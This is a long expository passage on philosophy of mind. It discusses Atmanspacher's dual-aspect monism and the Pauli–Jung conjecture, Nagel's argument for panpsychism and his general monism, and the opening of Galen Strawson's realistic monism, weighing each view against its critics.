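Jung was especially interested in what he called synchronicity. Atmanspacher gives three conditions for two events to be synchronistic: one is inner and the other outer, a direct causal link between them is absurd or inconceivable, and they share a meaning. In Jung's best-known case, a patient was telling him her dream about a golden scarab when a similar beetle tapped at the window. A sceptic will say that such coincidences are bound to happen sometimes, and that people remember them and forget the times when nothing matched. Pauli conceded in 1952 that natural laws cannot capture synchronistic events, because such events are not reproducible. He preferred to start with correlations that are always reproducible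 and treat synchronicity as a special case.

Following Pauli, Atmanspacher distinguishes structural from induced correlations between mind and matter. Structural correlations are reproducible, such as the link between stress and blood pressure. Induced correlations are rarer and unstable. He attributes them to a back-reaction, in which becoming aware of something unconscious changes the underlying reality, and this change then appears in both mind and matter. The analogy is with quantum measurement, which alters the measured system uncontrollably.

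### Starting from parts or from a whole

In *Dual-Aspect Monism and the Deep Structure of Meaning* (2022), Atmanspacher and the philosopher of physics Dean Rickles gave the conjecture its present form. They also claimed support from four other physicists: Arthur Eddington, John Wheeler, David Bohm and Basil Hiley. Eddington's support is doubtful, since he concluded that the stuff of the world is mind-stuff.

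Atmanspacher and Rickles defend what they call a decompositional view, on which reality is at bottom one undivided whole, and mind and matter appear when it splits. Atmanspacher (2024), in *Psychophysical neutrality and its descendants*, contrasts this with a compositional view, on which reality consists of neutral elements that form a mind in one arrangement and a body in another. Atmanspacher compares the split to symmetry breaking in physics. A plain circle looks the same however far we turn it. If we mark one point on it, that point differs from the others, although we have not assembled the circle from parts.

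This view avoids the question of how tiny minds could add up to a large one, but it raises the question of how one whole could divide into many subjects.

Atmanspacher names William James and Bertrand Russell as the best-known holders of the compositional view, which makes them dual-aspect monists in his classification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies them as neutral monists. According to the encyclopedia, both views posit an underlying reality that is neither mental nor physical, but the elements of neutral monism have no mental or physical aspects. Atmanspacher had made a similar distinction in 2018, writing that mind and matter reduce to the neutral domain in neutral monism but not in dual-aspect monism.

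If dual-aspect monism requires irreducible sides, it excludes James and Russell, who held that a mind is just neutral elements grouped in the right way. The best argument for including Russell is his later theory, in which we know the structure of events from physics and the quality of a few of them from experience. Critics see two irreducible sides in this theory. Russell could answer that a quality such as redness is not mental in itself, so the dispute partly depends on whether we classify redness as mental.

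### What the formal sketch derives

Atmanspacher expresses the decompositional view in notation from physics. The symbol ψ stands for a state, the condition a system is in. An observable is a property we can assign values to, such as temperature or pain rated from 0 to 10. Each observable sorts the possible states into cells. For instance, a thermometer that shows only whole degrees puts 20.1 and 20.2 degrees into the same cell. Atmanspacher calls a state whole relative to an observable that does not divide it. The *unus mundus* is the limiting case, in which all possible states form a single cell.

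Let ψₘ be a mental state, such as the woman's pain, and ψₚ a physical state, such as the firing of her neurons. Let ψₙ be a state of the neutral reality. The central claim is:

ψₙ ≠ ψₘ ⊗ ψₚ

The sign ⊗ combines two states into a joint state in which each keeps its own definite condition. If one coin shows heads and another shows tails, their joint state is a product of this kind, because describing each coin describes the pair completely. The formula therefore means that the neutral state is not a mental state combined with a physical one.

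The neutral state then decomposes:

ψₙ → ψₘ ⊗ ψₚ

After this step, there is a pain and a firing pattern. Atmanspacher (2020), in *The Pauli–Jung Conjecture and Its Relatives*, holds that the correlation between them arises in the same process, since both come from ψₙ.

His model is quantum entanglement. Physicists can prepare two particles whose joint state is not a product of two separate states, so that neither particle has a definite spin of its own. If they measure both spins along the same direction, they always get opposite results, although which particle is "up" varies at random. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed how to test whether the particles had carried matching instructions from their source. In one version of his test, the measurements on the two particles have settings *a* or *a′* and *b* or *b′*. Count "up" as +1 and "down" as −1, and let *E* be the average product of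 the two results. If the particles carry instructions and neither measurement affects the other, then:

|*E*(*a*,*b*) − *E*(*a*,*b′*) + *E*(*a′*,*b*) + *E*(*a′*,*b′*)| ≤ 2

Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found values above 2.

Atmanspacher calls the transfer to mind and matter a "pull-back metaphor", meaning we use a familiar field to think about an unfamiliar one. Physicists can write down the entangled state and calculate how often each pair of results will occur, but nobody has written down a neutral state or a rule for calculating which pains go with which firing patterns. Atmanspacher also assumes that the neutral domain has no mental and physical parts, so the formula with ≠ restates this and doesn't prove it.

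Atmanspacher does not derive the correlation between mind and matter either. Each measurement of an entangled pair ends in a product state, and the correlation between the particles shows only over many repetitions. He accepts that correlations between mind and matter are different, since they involve subjective experience and do not reduce to statistics. But physicists need statistics for Bell's test, which gives them a reason to reject the idea that particles carry matching instructions. Atmanspacher has no comparable evidence for his claim that the neutral state limits what can appear without fixing it in advance.

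### The case from correlations

The strongest argument for dual-aspect monism is that it explains why experiences and brain events go together. Dualists can add laws that connect the two, but they must then accept those laws as a further assumption. Dual-aspect monists expect the correlation because both sides come from one source. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together for a similar reason, without either causing the other. Closer To Truth's *Atmanspacher's Dual-Aspect Monism* quotes Atmanspacher describing the correlations as "remnants reflecting the lost holism of the underlying reality".

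The argument is also consistent with causal closure, since neurons and muscles are enough to explain the woman's arm movement. But it may imply that her pain does nothing, which is a serious objection if pain is supposed to make her arm move.

Atmanspacher compares the present understanding of mind and matter to physics before James Clerk Maxwell. In the early nineteenth century, a compass needle that swung when someone switched on a nearby electric current would have looked like magic, because physicists treated electricity and magnetism as unrelated. Maxwell described both in one theory. The comparison shows what a successful common basis would look like, but dual-aspect monists have no equations like Maxwell's, which physicists can use to calculate how a given current affects a needle.

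The common source of mind and matter explains why they correlate at all, but not why a particular firing pattern goes with pain rather than the taste of lemon. A similar worry has come up in neuropsychoanalysis, which joins brain science to psychoanalysis and has dual-aspect monism as its philosophical basis. According to *A transcendental materialist frame for neuropsychoanalysis* (2024), some critics within the field fear that appeals to one shared reality hide the difference between what the two disciplines study.

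Atmanspacher also draws on an analysis of many brain-imaging studies, which found that one mental task can be associated with activity in different brain regions, and that activity in one region can be associated with several tasks. He concludes that neither mind nor matter has priority over the other. But scanners and labels such as "memory task" are both coarse, so a physicalist could expect the same result.

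Atmanspacher and Rickles connect the two sides through meaning instead of statistics. A thought is linked to matter by referring to a thing. They use the logician Gottlob Frege's word "sense" for a deeper relation they posit between each side and the neutral reality. The psychologist Edward Kelly (2023), in *Best Way Forward or Unnecessary Detour?*, objects that meanings are mental, so a reality with meaning at its base fits idealism better. Atmanspacher replies that meaning is a relation and belongs to neither side alone. He adds that people don't simply make meanings up, because they can be wrong about what something means. This shows that meaning isn't up to each individual, but it could still depend on there being minds.

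### What is an aspect?

Critics often say that dual-aspect monism is really property dualism. Property dualists hold that one thing, such as a brain, has two irreducible kinds of property, mental and physical. If an aspect is a property, dual-aspect monists seem to hold the same view. David Skrbina, who defends dual-aspect monism, replies that aspects are not properties, but this helps only if someone can say what aspects are.

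Hashemi (2024), in *How to Understand Russellian Panpsychism*, defines an aspect as a way in which we can correctly conceive of and accurately describe a thing's essence, which is what it is to be that thing. Hashemi argues that an essence is not an additional thing, since it would then need an essence of its own, and so on without end. Aspects therefore add nothing to the list of what exists, but they are still real in his view because the essence itself makes the descriptions accurate.

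Hashemi illustrates this with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Each description captures only part of what the drawing is. He admits that the example is imperfect. Someone who sees only the rabbit has the whole drawing in view and could work out that it also looks like a duck, whereas nobody could work out what pain feels like from a complete description of neurons.

Jiri Benovsky had warned that if aspects are real features of things, they become properties and the view becomes property dualism. He therefore treated them as perspectives and moved towards neutral monism. Hashemi's definition does not fully escape this difficulty. If two features of the essence make the mental and the physical descriptions true, they look like two properties. If a single feature makes both true, the duality lies only in our descriptions. John Heil accepts this second result, and his view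 is close to physicalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that "pain" and a neural term can apply to the same thing without naming two properties, and he leaves the nature of that thing to physics.

Hashemi uses his definition to interpret the panpsychist form of Russellian monism, on which the quiddities beneath mass and charge are experiences. He rejects two other readings:

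- **Property dualism.** If a physical property could have had a different experience beneath it, with the same effects, the experience seems to make no difference. If the two necessarily go together, zombies are impossible, although panpsychists often rely on zombies to argue against physicalism.
- **Idealism.** If everything physical derives from experiences, panpsychists must explain how experiences produce the structure of space and time. No one has done this, and the gap resembles the one that physicalists face with pain.

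Hashemi concludes that there is one basic kind of property, with a mental and a physical aspect that cannot occur apart. He explains that we can conceive of zombies even if they are impossible, because we can think of one aspect without the other. This explanation weakens the zombie argument against physicalism, which depends on the step from conceivability to possibility. A physicalist can also say that we conceive of zombies only because we have two sets of concepts.

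Atmanspacher classes panpsychism the opposite way, as a kind of dualism, because he thinks it makes both mental and physical states fundamental. This fits panpsychists who regard experience as an extra property that particles have alongside mass and charge, but not those who regard it as the thing whose structure physics describes. The disagreement also reflects different ideas of the basis of mind and matter, which is both mental and physical for Hashemi and neither for Atmanspacher.

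| View | The basis in itself | How mind and matter relate to it |
|---|---|---|
| Spinoza | One substance that is both thinking and extended | They are the same modes, conceived through different attributes |
| Atmanspacher | An undivided whole that is neither mental nor physical | They appear when the whole decomposes, and do not reduce to it |
| Hashemi | Properties whose essence is both mental and physical | They are two accurate but partial descriptions of that essence |
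| Neutral monism, for comparison | Many elements that are neither mental nor physical | They are groups of elements, and reduce to them |

### The evidence from exceptional experiences

Atmanspacher also claims empirical support. If mind and matter are normally correlated to a certain degree, experiences should deviate from that norm in two ways. In coincidence experiences, the two seem more connected than usual, as when a dream appears to match a distant event. In dissociation experiences, they seem less connected, as when people feel that they have left their bodies or cannot control them. Two further classes cover unusual experiences located only in the outer world or only in the mind.

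Fach, Atmanspacher and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparative Study of Exceptional Experiences of Clients Seeking Advice*, tested this classification. They drew on the records of 1,649 people who had contacted the Freiburg institute's counselling service between 1996 and 2006. Earlier work had used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of answers that tend to occur together, on 1,465 of these cases. It gave six patterns:

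| Pattern | Share |
|---|---|
| Poltergeists and apparitions | 32% |
| Extrasensory perception | 25% |
| Inner voices and similar influences | 23% |
| An outer presence, or nightmare | 9% |
| Meaningful coincidences | 6% |
| Automatic movements and mediumship | 5% |

The researchers then wrote a questionnaire with eight items for each of the four classes, and people rated each item from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). In 2011, 176 former clients completed it. Recruiters also invited 5,000 people chosen to represent the Swiss population by gender, age and education, and 1,580 responded. Both groups reported the same kinds of experience, but the clients reported them more often and more intensely.

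Such experiences are common if we define them broadly. *Help-Seeking in People with Exceptional Experiences* reports that 91% of the Swiss respondents had had at least one, but its examples include déjà vu. The 2026 review *Beyond self, time, and space* argues that they are too widespread for mental disorder alone to explain them.

When the researchers set the analysis to extract four factors from the former clients' answers, the factors matched the four classes. Factor loadings measure how closely an item follows a factor, with 1 as the maximum. *Corrigendum* (Fach, Atmanspacher and colleagues, 2015) reprinted the table of loadings to fix misprints. In that table, the highest loading on the coincidence factor is 0.80, for foreseeing future events, and the highest on the dissociation factor is 0.75, for bodily manipulation during sleep.

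When the number of factors was not fixed at four, the usual statistical rule gave eight, two for each class. Fach and colleagues think this makes it unlikely that the questionnaire's layout produced the result. But the questionnaire presented the items class by class, each class with its own explanation, so if the layout had influenced the answers, one would also expect factors that stay within a class. The six older patterns do not have this problem, because counsellors recorded those cases without the questionnaire.

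Even a perfect match would not support dual-aspect monism over its rivals. The researchers based their four classes on a few ideas from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that each person builds a model of the self and a model of the world. Philosophers usually read his theory as an attempt to explain the mind by brain activity. IGPP's *Exceptional Experiences and Altered States of Consciousness* acknowledges that the approach "permits various interpretations". Atmanspacher also notes that the data reflect how clients see their experiences, not whether the events took place. The study therefore shows that reports of strange experiences fall into recognisable groups, but not that dreams foresee anything or that mind and matter share a neutral source.

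### Slow answers and power laws

Another argument uses Jung's word-association experiment of 1910. Jung read out a hundred words and timed how long the subject took to answer each with the first thing that came to mind. Atmanspacher suggests that slow answers reveal active archetypes, because the subject finds these associations harder to express.

George Hogenson, a Jungian analyst, reanalysed the data in 2005. He ranked each person's answer times from slowest to fastest and found that they roughly followed a power law:

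*T*(*r*) = *C* / *r*ˢ

Here *r* is the rank, *T* is the time of the answer at that rank, *C* is the slowest time, and *s* measures how steeply the times fall. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the graph is a straight line with slope −*s*. If *s* is 0, all the answers take equally long. If *s* is 0.5, the fourth-slowest answer takes half as long as the slowest, and the hundredth takes a tenth as long. Hogenson found that *s* was close to zero in healthy people and increased with neuroticism.

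Atmanspacher doesn't report the number of subjects or any measure of how well the line fits. Ranked times always fall, and with only a hundred points, several other curves can look nearly straight on such a graph. The difference between the groups may well be real, but a simpler explanation is that anxious people hesitate over words that upset them. To support the archetypes, researchers would need a prediction that this explanation does not also make.

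Atmanspacher suggests that people whose answers give a steeper slope should also have exceptional experiences that depart further from ordinary correlations, but he reports no test of this. He also holds that an experience that can be reproduced in a laboratory is not exceptional, which makes the most striking cases almost impossible to test. Parapsychologists have also criticised this approach. Radin (2023), in *A Metaphysical Theory Connecting Mind, Matter, and Meaning*, calls the supporting research qualitative. Kelly criticises Atmanspacher and Rickles for dismissing laboratory experiments on telepathy and similar phenomena, which Jung and Pauli found convincing. Most psychologists do not find them convincing, so leaving them out does not weaken the case.

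### How does one reality become two?

Atmanspacher admits that there is no detailed account of how the neutral reality manifests itself as mind and matter. The most developed proposal, by Bohm and Hiley, covers only matter. They showed how certain algebraic structures, which they regarded as a hidden order beneath space and time, could give rise to the mathematical objects of quantum mechanics. Atmanspacher notes that nobody has worked out an equivalent for the mind.

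He describes physical states as arising through observation, which raises the question of how a physical world could have existed before anyone observed it. He answers that symmetry breaking happens in nature without any mental activity, as when a liquid freezes into a crystal. This explains how distinctions can arise without observers, but not why one of them should be the distinction between mind and matter.

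To Kelly, decomposition resembles the pre-established harmony of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that God had set minds and bodies going in step, like two clocks. Spinoza can reply that there is only one series of events, so nothing has to be kept in step. The objection is harder for Atmanspacher to answer, because he thinks the neutral state leaves a range of outcomes open on each side. Something must then ensure that the neural firing that follows a burn is accompanied by pain and not by a pleasant warmth. For entangled particles, the equations ensure that the measurement results match.

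Kelly also asks about someone who takes a psychedelic drug and finds that the world begins to look strange. It seems obvious that the drug causes the experience. Atmanspacher could say that the drug alters the neutral reality, which then alters the mind, but he reserves this kind of back-reaction for rare correlations that nobody can reproduce, and drugs affect people quite predictably. He would have to treat the chemical change and the strange experience as joint manifestations of one source, and explain why swallowing a pill so reliably comes before both.

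Kelly, who favours idealism, concludes that Atmanspacher and Rickles have replaced the hard problem with two new ones, since they must explain how consciousness arises and how matter arises from something that is neither. Hashemi avoids this by making experience part of the underlying reality, but he accepts that he must then explain how the simple experiences of particles could form a single human mind.

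## Thomas Nagel's general monism

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel has argued for fifty years that the physical sciences give an incomplete account of nature. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) he favoured a form of neutral monism on which the basic constituents of the universe have properties that explain both its physical and its mental character. This monism is general because it covers all matter, not just brains. Like Spinoza, Nagel thinks mind and matter have a single source. He reached this view by asking what ordinary matter must be like if it can make up an animal that feels pain.

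Nagel's reason for doubting that physics can answer this question comes from his 1974 essay, which Nagel (2024) reprinted in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. A person can imagine flying at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Scientists can still learn everything about a bat's brain, because they make progress by relying less on any particular point of view. A Martian who could not see could understand lightning as an electrical discharge and miss nothing about the lightning itself. But an experience exists only from a point of view, so a description that leaves out the point of view also leaves out the experience.

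Nagel did not conclude that physicalism is false. He compared it to an ancient Greek philosopher's claim that matter is energy, which might be true even though nobody at the time could have understood how.

### The argument for panpsychism

In *Panpsychism* (1979), Nagel argued that four plausible premises seem to imply that the basic constituents of matter have mental properties, even when they are not part of anything alive:

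1. **Material composition.** Living things consist entirely of matter, and any matter could become part of one.
2. **Nonreductionism.** Ordinary mental states, such as sensations and emotions, are not physical properties of an organism, and its physical properties do not imply them.
3. **Realism.** Mental states are nevertheless properties of the organism, since there is no soul for them to belong to.
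4. **Nonemergence.** All the properties of a complex system, apart from its relations to other things, derive from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another.

By the third premise, the pain of the woman who burns her hand is a property of her body. By the fourth, it derives from the properties of the particles in her body, and by the second, their physical properties are not enough to produce it. The particles must therefore have other properties. By the first premise, there is nothing special about these particles. Nagel imagines growing grass on earth in matter brought from another galaxy. A cow eats the grass, a pregnant woman drinks the cow's milk, and some of the matter ends up in her child's brain. So all matter must have the extra properties. Because the same matter could also have become part of a bat or a fly, these properties must be able to produce many different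 kinds of experience.

Nagel calls the extra properties "proto-mental" and supposes that the components of a point of view do not have points of view themselves, so his view does not imply that rocks and trees are conscious. But he thinks we know too little to rule out consciousness in other complex systems, even one as large as a galaxy.

Nagel calls the properties nonphysical because of how we could discover them. Physicists start from things we can observe in space and time and infer whatever explains them, such as mass, charge and fields. He argues that physical evidence alone would never justify inferring a property that implies consciousness. For example, someone who infers from a drought that the rain god is angry relies on what they know about human motives as well as on the weather.

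Nagel also considers whether explanations of mental and physical phenomena might lead back to a common source. If they did, the basic properties would be neither mental nor physical, and a pain could be part of the physical cause of a movement once we had analysed both far enough. He says this "could still be called panpsychism", because nonphysical properties of matter would still give rise to minds. His later view develops this suggestion.

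### Whether to accept the premises

The fourth premise depends on a disputed view of causation. On accounts that go back to David Hume, one thing causes another only in the sense that things of the first kind are regularly followed by things of the second. If so, there may be nothing to explain beyond the fact that a certain brain state always goes with pain. Nagel replies that true causes make their effects happen. Given what water and heat are, water at normal pressure cannot be heated beyond a certain point without boiling. The arrangement and properties of a diamond's atoms determine its shape and weight. He thinks brain states must necessitate pain in a similar way, and since their known properties don't show how, he infers that they have properties we don't know about. A philosopher who accepts a regularity account can reject this inference.

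Nagel did not accept the conclusion. He thought each premise more plausible than its denial, but not necessarily more plausible than the denial of panpsychism, and he added panpsychism to a list of "mutually incompatible and hopelessly unacceptable" solutions to the mind–body problem. He also described what one would have to accept in order to reject the argument.

| Premise denied | Result, according to Nagel |
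|---|---|
| Material composition | Dualism, which still has to explain how body and soul affect each other |
| Nonreductionism | Some form of reductionism, whose only appeal is that it makes the problem go away |
| Realism | Mental states are real but belong to neither organisms nor souls, and nobody has a workable account of how |
| Nonemergence | Irreducible laws link complex brain states to experiences, so that nothing necessitates the experiences |

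### The search for a missing concept

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel proposed a dual-aspect theory, on which a thing's mental and physical properties can both be essential to it. He admitted that the theory indicated only roughly where the truth might lie. It did not explain why the two kinds of property should go together.

He took up that question in a lecture published as Nagel (1998), *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*. He argued that the link between mind and brain is necessary in both directions, although nobody could discover it just by thinking about the concepts of pain and neuron. Some concepts settle such matters without research, as the concept of number rules out the number 379 having parents. Others leave room for discovery, as the concept of blood leaves open what blood consists of. Nagel places the concept of mind between these two. It does not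 rule out a pain having physical parts, but it gives us no idea what this could mean.

Nagel compares the situation to what people thought about sound before anyone knew that sounds are waves. The claim that a sound has tiny physical parts would have had no clear meaning then, yet it was true. Nagel points out that the comparison has a limit. Physicists could identify sound with waves because they could treat the way it sounds to us as a separate matter, an effect on listeners, but nobody can explain pain while setting aside the way it feels.

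Nagel conjectures that pain has three essential features: how it feels, what it does and what happens in the brain. On his view, the feeling and the brain state each guarantee the other, and both guarantee the typical effects, such as pulling one's hand away. The effects do not guarantee either of them, so a machine could react to damage as we do without being in pain. The view also implies that an alien with a completely different physiology could not taste a cigar exactly as a human does. Philosophers who think that very different physical systems could share an experience will reject this.

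If Nagel is right, zombies are impossible, so he has to explain why they seem possible. He does so by distinguishing two kinds of imagination. We imagine a brain by putting ourselves in a state like that of seeing one, and we imagine a pain by putting ourselves in a state resembling pain. The two acts are independent, so we could always imagine the brain without the pain, even if the two were necessarily connected. Pereira (2024), in *Nagel's Explanation of the Illusion of Contingency*, distinguishes this 1974 explanation from a later one based on the three essential features. On the later explanation, our concept of pain captures only part of what pain is.

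Nagel thereby gives up the zombie argument as Chalmers uses it. Like physicalists who hold that neural activity necessitates pain although nobody could deduce the pain from it, he accepts a necessary connection that we cannot see. He differs from them in insisting that this connection must have an explanation. He thinks the explanation would require a third concept, neither mental nor physical, from which both the feeling and the brain state followed.

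The behaviour of gases illustrates what such a concept would achieve. When a gas is heated in a sealed container, its pressure rises with its temperature. The two must rise together, though they may seem merely correlated, because both depend on the kinetic energy of the molecules. Nagel warns that the comparison is only partial, because the gas example explains one physical thing by another.

### The psychophysical nexus

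Nagel (2000), in *The Psychophysical Nexus*, developed this idea at greater length to block the argument from our dualistic concepts to property dualism. He restated it in a 2023 lecture, which appears in the 2024 book. Injury typically causes pain, and pain typically causes avoidance, but these connections run through nerves and muscles that are not part of the pain. If we trace them inwards, we should reach a central state where the causes end and the effects begin. Nagel suggests that this state necessarily has its tendencies to produce behaviour, and that pain is what it feels like from the inside. Similarly, dehydration leads to thirst through detectors of blood volume, and thirst leads to drinking through the muscles, but these pathways only connect a central state to the rest of the body.

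On this account, the feeling and the brain state are the inner and outer aspects of one state, so they have the same causes and effects, and neither causes the other. Thirst therefore does make the woman drink, without an extra law by which feelings act on neurons. Nagel recommends starting the search with simple pleasures, pains, hunger and thirst, where the connection between feeling and behaviour is most direct.

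He leaves open how far down such states go. They might appear only in complex systems such as brains, which would conflict with the fourth premise of his 1979 argument if nothing in the properties of atoms accounted for them. If they go all the way down, the basic constituents of the world are neither mental nor physical. Nagel calls panpsychism "dualism all the way down" and his own view "monism all the way down". For example, if an electron has a charge and also a faint experience, we can ask why the two go together, just as we asked about neurons and pain. Nagel wants a single property that would explain both.

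### Why nature has to make sense

In *Mind and Cosmos* Nagel gives the demand for explanation a much larger role. He assumes that nature is intelligible, meaning that its systematic features have explanations we could in principle understand. On this assumption, the regular appearance of conscious animals, for example, cannot be a coincidence or a brute fact.

He also argues that finding the cause of something may not explain it. When someone types "3 + 5" into a calculator, a complete account of its circuits explains why a certain shape lights up on the screen, but not why the calculator gives the right answer. To explain that, we need to know that a designer built it to follow the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, a purely physical theory of evolution might explain how animals with complex brains came to exist, and those brains might always produce consciousness. But Nagel thinks the theory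 would not explain why the animals were conscious, which is one of the most important facts about them. He infers that the explanation must include something besides physics, but he doesn't infer that anyone designed the animals.

Nagel distinguishes the constitutive question of how certain complex physical systems are also mental from the historical question of how such systems came to exist. A constitutive answer can be reductive, explaining the whole by its parts, or it can rely on new laws that apply only once matter reaches a certain complexity. Nagel prefers the reductive answer, for much the same reason that he denied emergence in 1979. Since animals consist of the same matter as everything else, he concludes that the properties that explain their minds must belong to all matter.

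The reductive answer does less well on the historical question. Nagel admits that we know nothing about proto-mental properties except that we need them to explain minds, whereas we can detect an electron's charge by its effects. Even if all matter has such properties, that does not explain why matter was likely to form conscious animals. He therefore suggests there may also be teleological laws, which favour certain outcomes, such as the existence of creatures for whom things can be good or bad. Thomas (2018) conjectures in *Intelligibility All the Way Down* that Nagel added these laws to fill this gap.

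*Mind and Cosmos* was controversial mainly because Nagel also doubted that physics, chemistry and natural selection made the origin and development of life likely in the time available. Thomas finds these doubts unconvincing. Many good theories conflict with common sense, and if biologists have only a sketch of an explanation, they should fill it in. But general monism doesn't depend on these doubts. If all matter had proto-mental properties, natural selection could have shaped bodies in the way biologists describe, and consciousness could have come with them. Nagel would not be satisfied with that history, but it is compatible with his answer to the constitutive question.

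### Neutral monism, dual-aspect monism or panpsychism?

*Mind and Cosmos* seems to contradict Nagel's earlier contrast between monism and panpsychism. In 2000, he described the basic constituents as neither physical nor mental. In the 2012 book, he describes them as both physical and nonphysical, and calls the view a form of panpsychism on which "all the elements of the physical world are also mental". He seems to have moved from the Neither View of neutrality to the Both View.

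Leopold Stubenberg, who co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on neutral monism, wrote to Nagel about the discrepancy. In his reply, which Thomas quotes, Nagel explained that the elements would be "neither merely physical nor merely mental" but necessarily both, or at least protomental as well as physical. Our concepts of the physical and the mental do not allow a direct necessary connection between the two, so the elements must have a more basic character that accounts for both.

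Commentators have classified Nagel's view differently. Waymel reads his later work as a defence of neutral monism, while Vallicella equates neutral monism about everything with panpsychism. Thomas thinks Nagel held a dual-aspect theory in 2000 and had replaced it with panpsychism by 2012. *The Evolution of Nagel's Panpsychism* (2018) examines whether the later view is panpsychism at all.

The change is probably smaller than Thomas suggests. In the 2023 lecture, eleven years after *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel repeated the contrast with panpsychism and said that the basis is neither mental nor physical "in the usual sense" but has both as essential aspects. In the preface to the 2024 book, he described the position of "The Psychophysical Nexus" as still promising. He seems to have combined the two descriptions all along, using "neither" for the basis's underlying character and "both" for what necessarily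 follows from it.

Dual-aspect monism with a neutral basis best fits this combination. Unlike the elements of Mach and Russell, Nagel's elements each have both sides, at least in 2012. The view does not attribute experiences to particles, as panpsychism in one sense does, since he allows that a proto-mental property need not involve a point of view. He called it panpsychism in 2012 because he was using the word broadly, as in 1979, for a view on which all matter has nonphysical properties that give rise to minds. In 2000 and 2023 he used it more narrowly, for a dualism that extends to the most basic level. On the broad use, many protoconsciousness theorists would also count as panpsychists.

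### A concept nobody has

The most obvious weakness of general monism is that its central concept does not exist. Nagel acknowledges this, calling his account pure speculation and the solution "at present" unimaginable, and he adds that describing what a theory would have to be like is not the same as producing it. Closer To Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos* lists him among those who challenge existing theories, rather than among the monists or panpsychists, because he cares more about showing how deep the problem is than about his own solution.

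Nagel's defence is that people have to look for a new kind of concept before they can find it. The history of science gives him some support, since the electromagnetic field was once a new concept. But physicists introduced fields to explain measurable effects and could calculate with them, whereas Nagel offers no measurement that would lead anyone to his properties. He does argue that they are not as empty as the "dormative virtue" that supposedly explains why opium puts people to sleep. Saying that opium has this virtue only restates that it puts people to sleep. Nagel's basic properties would imply that minds exist, but the existence of minds would not imply those particular properties. The hypothesis is therefore not trivial, but this does not make it testable.

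Nagel says that if physical concepts and laws alone could explain the whole sequence from dehydration to drinking equally well, he would see no sufficient reason to prefer his monism to property dualism, with consciousness as a side effect. This puts his view at considerable risk, because many scientists and philosophers expect such an explanation. His suggestion that a mental cause could turn out to be part of the physical cause may reduce the risk, but only if the underlying properties contribute something to the explanation that physics cannot supply without them.

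### Do mental states belong to organisms?

Another way out is to deny realism, the premise Nagel found most troubling in 1979. He wrote that a frightened mouse did not strike him as a frightened "small material object". He considered a view he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein, on which we can say when it is appropriate to call someone frightened, but nothing informative about which thing must have which property for this to be true. Nagel thought this view relied too much on human language. He held that if creatures came out of a spaceship and we couldn't tell whether they were conscious or mere machines, there would still be a fact about whether there was something it was like to be them.

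Unwin, in *Nagel, Panpsychism and Realism*, develops the alternative by comparing judgements about minds with moral judgements. Expressivists in ethics hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it and does not report a special property of it. They therefore don't have to look for tiny "protomoral" properties in the particles involved. Unwin suggests that when we judge a bat to be in pain, we likewise project an empathic attitude onto it. We can empathise with a bat to some extent, but not with a part of its brain or a pebble, so the question of what mental properties the bat's parts have does not arise.

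This need not mean that bats are conscious only because we think so. Expressivists hold that cruelty would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, and Unwin says something similar about minds. He accepts that a pigeon's colour experience has a reality beyond what we can imagine. But then the problem seems to remain, since we can still ask what about the pigeon makes it conscious. The proposal is also least convincing in one's own case, because the woman at the stove doesn't find out that she is in pain by empathising with herself.

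### Could consciousness be a brute fact?

Critics can also say that Nagel expects too much of nature. According to Thomas, several critics have willingly given up Nagel's standard of intelligibility. Nagel accepts that explanations end somewhere, and the basic laws of physics may have no further explanation. A dualist such as Chalmers can therefore add basic laws connecting brain states to experiences and claim to leave no more unexplained than a physicist does.

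Nagel answers that the two kinds of law differ. Physicists' basic laws apply to simple things everywhere, and the behaviour of complex things follows from them. Laws of emergence would apply only to certain very complicated arrangements of matter, and would first take effect billions of years after the universe began. He finds it incredible that a whole made of purely physical parts should have a feature that nothing in the parts accounts for, however regularly this happens. This is a reason to look for a deeper explanation, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Dualists can also reply that the laws might link experience to some simple feature of physical systems that exists everywhere.

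Vallicella agrees that consciousness cannot be a brute fact, but denies that nature's intelligibility must come from within nature, because he thinks it could come from God. Nagel objects that theism moves the explanation outside the world and does not explain how creatures like us fit into the natural order. That objection persuades only those who already expect the explanation to lie within nature. Someone who shares Nagel's dissatisfaction with physicalism can therefore agree that consciousness needs an explanation without agreeing that the explanation lies in matter.

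## Galen Strawson's argument for panpsychism

Nagel's argument does not apply to people who look to God instead of matter to explain consciousness. The British philosopher Galen Strawson addresses a narrower audience, people who already believe that everything in the universe is physical. In *Realistic Monism* (2006), he argues that if they also believe that experiences are real, they have to accept panpsychism. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper with seventeen commentaries, nearly all of them critical, and a reply by Strawson almost a hundred pages long. Sam Coleman, in *The Real Combination Problem*, credits Strawson with bringing panpsychism to the attention of mainstream philosophers of mind.

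### Real physicalism

Strawson starts from what he calls real physicalism, the view that experience exists and that everything concrete is physical. "Concrete" covers whatever exists in space and time, or at least in time, so it includes stoves and pains but not numbers. Pains are therefore physical. For a real physicalist, contrasting the mental with the physical is like contrasting cows with animals.

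Strawson therefore accepts that the pain of the woman who touches the stove is "really just neurons firing". Physicalists usually mean by this that a full scientific account of the neurons would leave nothing out, but Strawson means that there is much more to neurons than physicists and neuroscientists can record. Chalmers defines physicalism as the view that the truths of a completed physics ground the truths about experience, and by that definition Strawson is not a physicalist.

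Strawson considers the existence of experience more certain than anything else. Daniel Dennett has suggested that experience only seems to have a felt quality. Strawson replies that if it seems to someone that she feels pain, this seeming is already an experience. He accuses Dennett of denying experience, and also philosophers who say that pain exists but is only a state with a certain function. One of these philosophers, William Lycan, objects that the charge depends on the highly contentious assumption that nobody could specify the nature of experience in non-experiential terms. Leopold Stubenberg, who reviewed the book version of the journal issue, counts about seven commentators who think this can be done.

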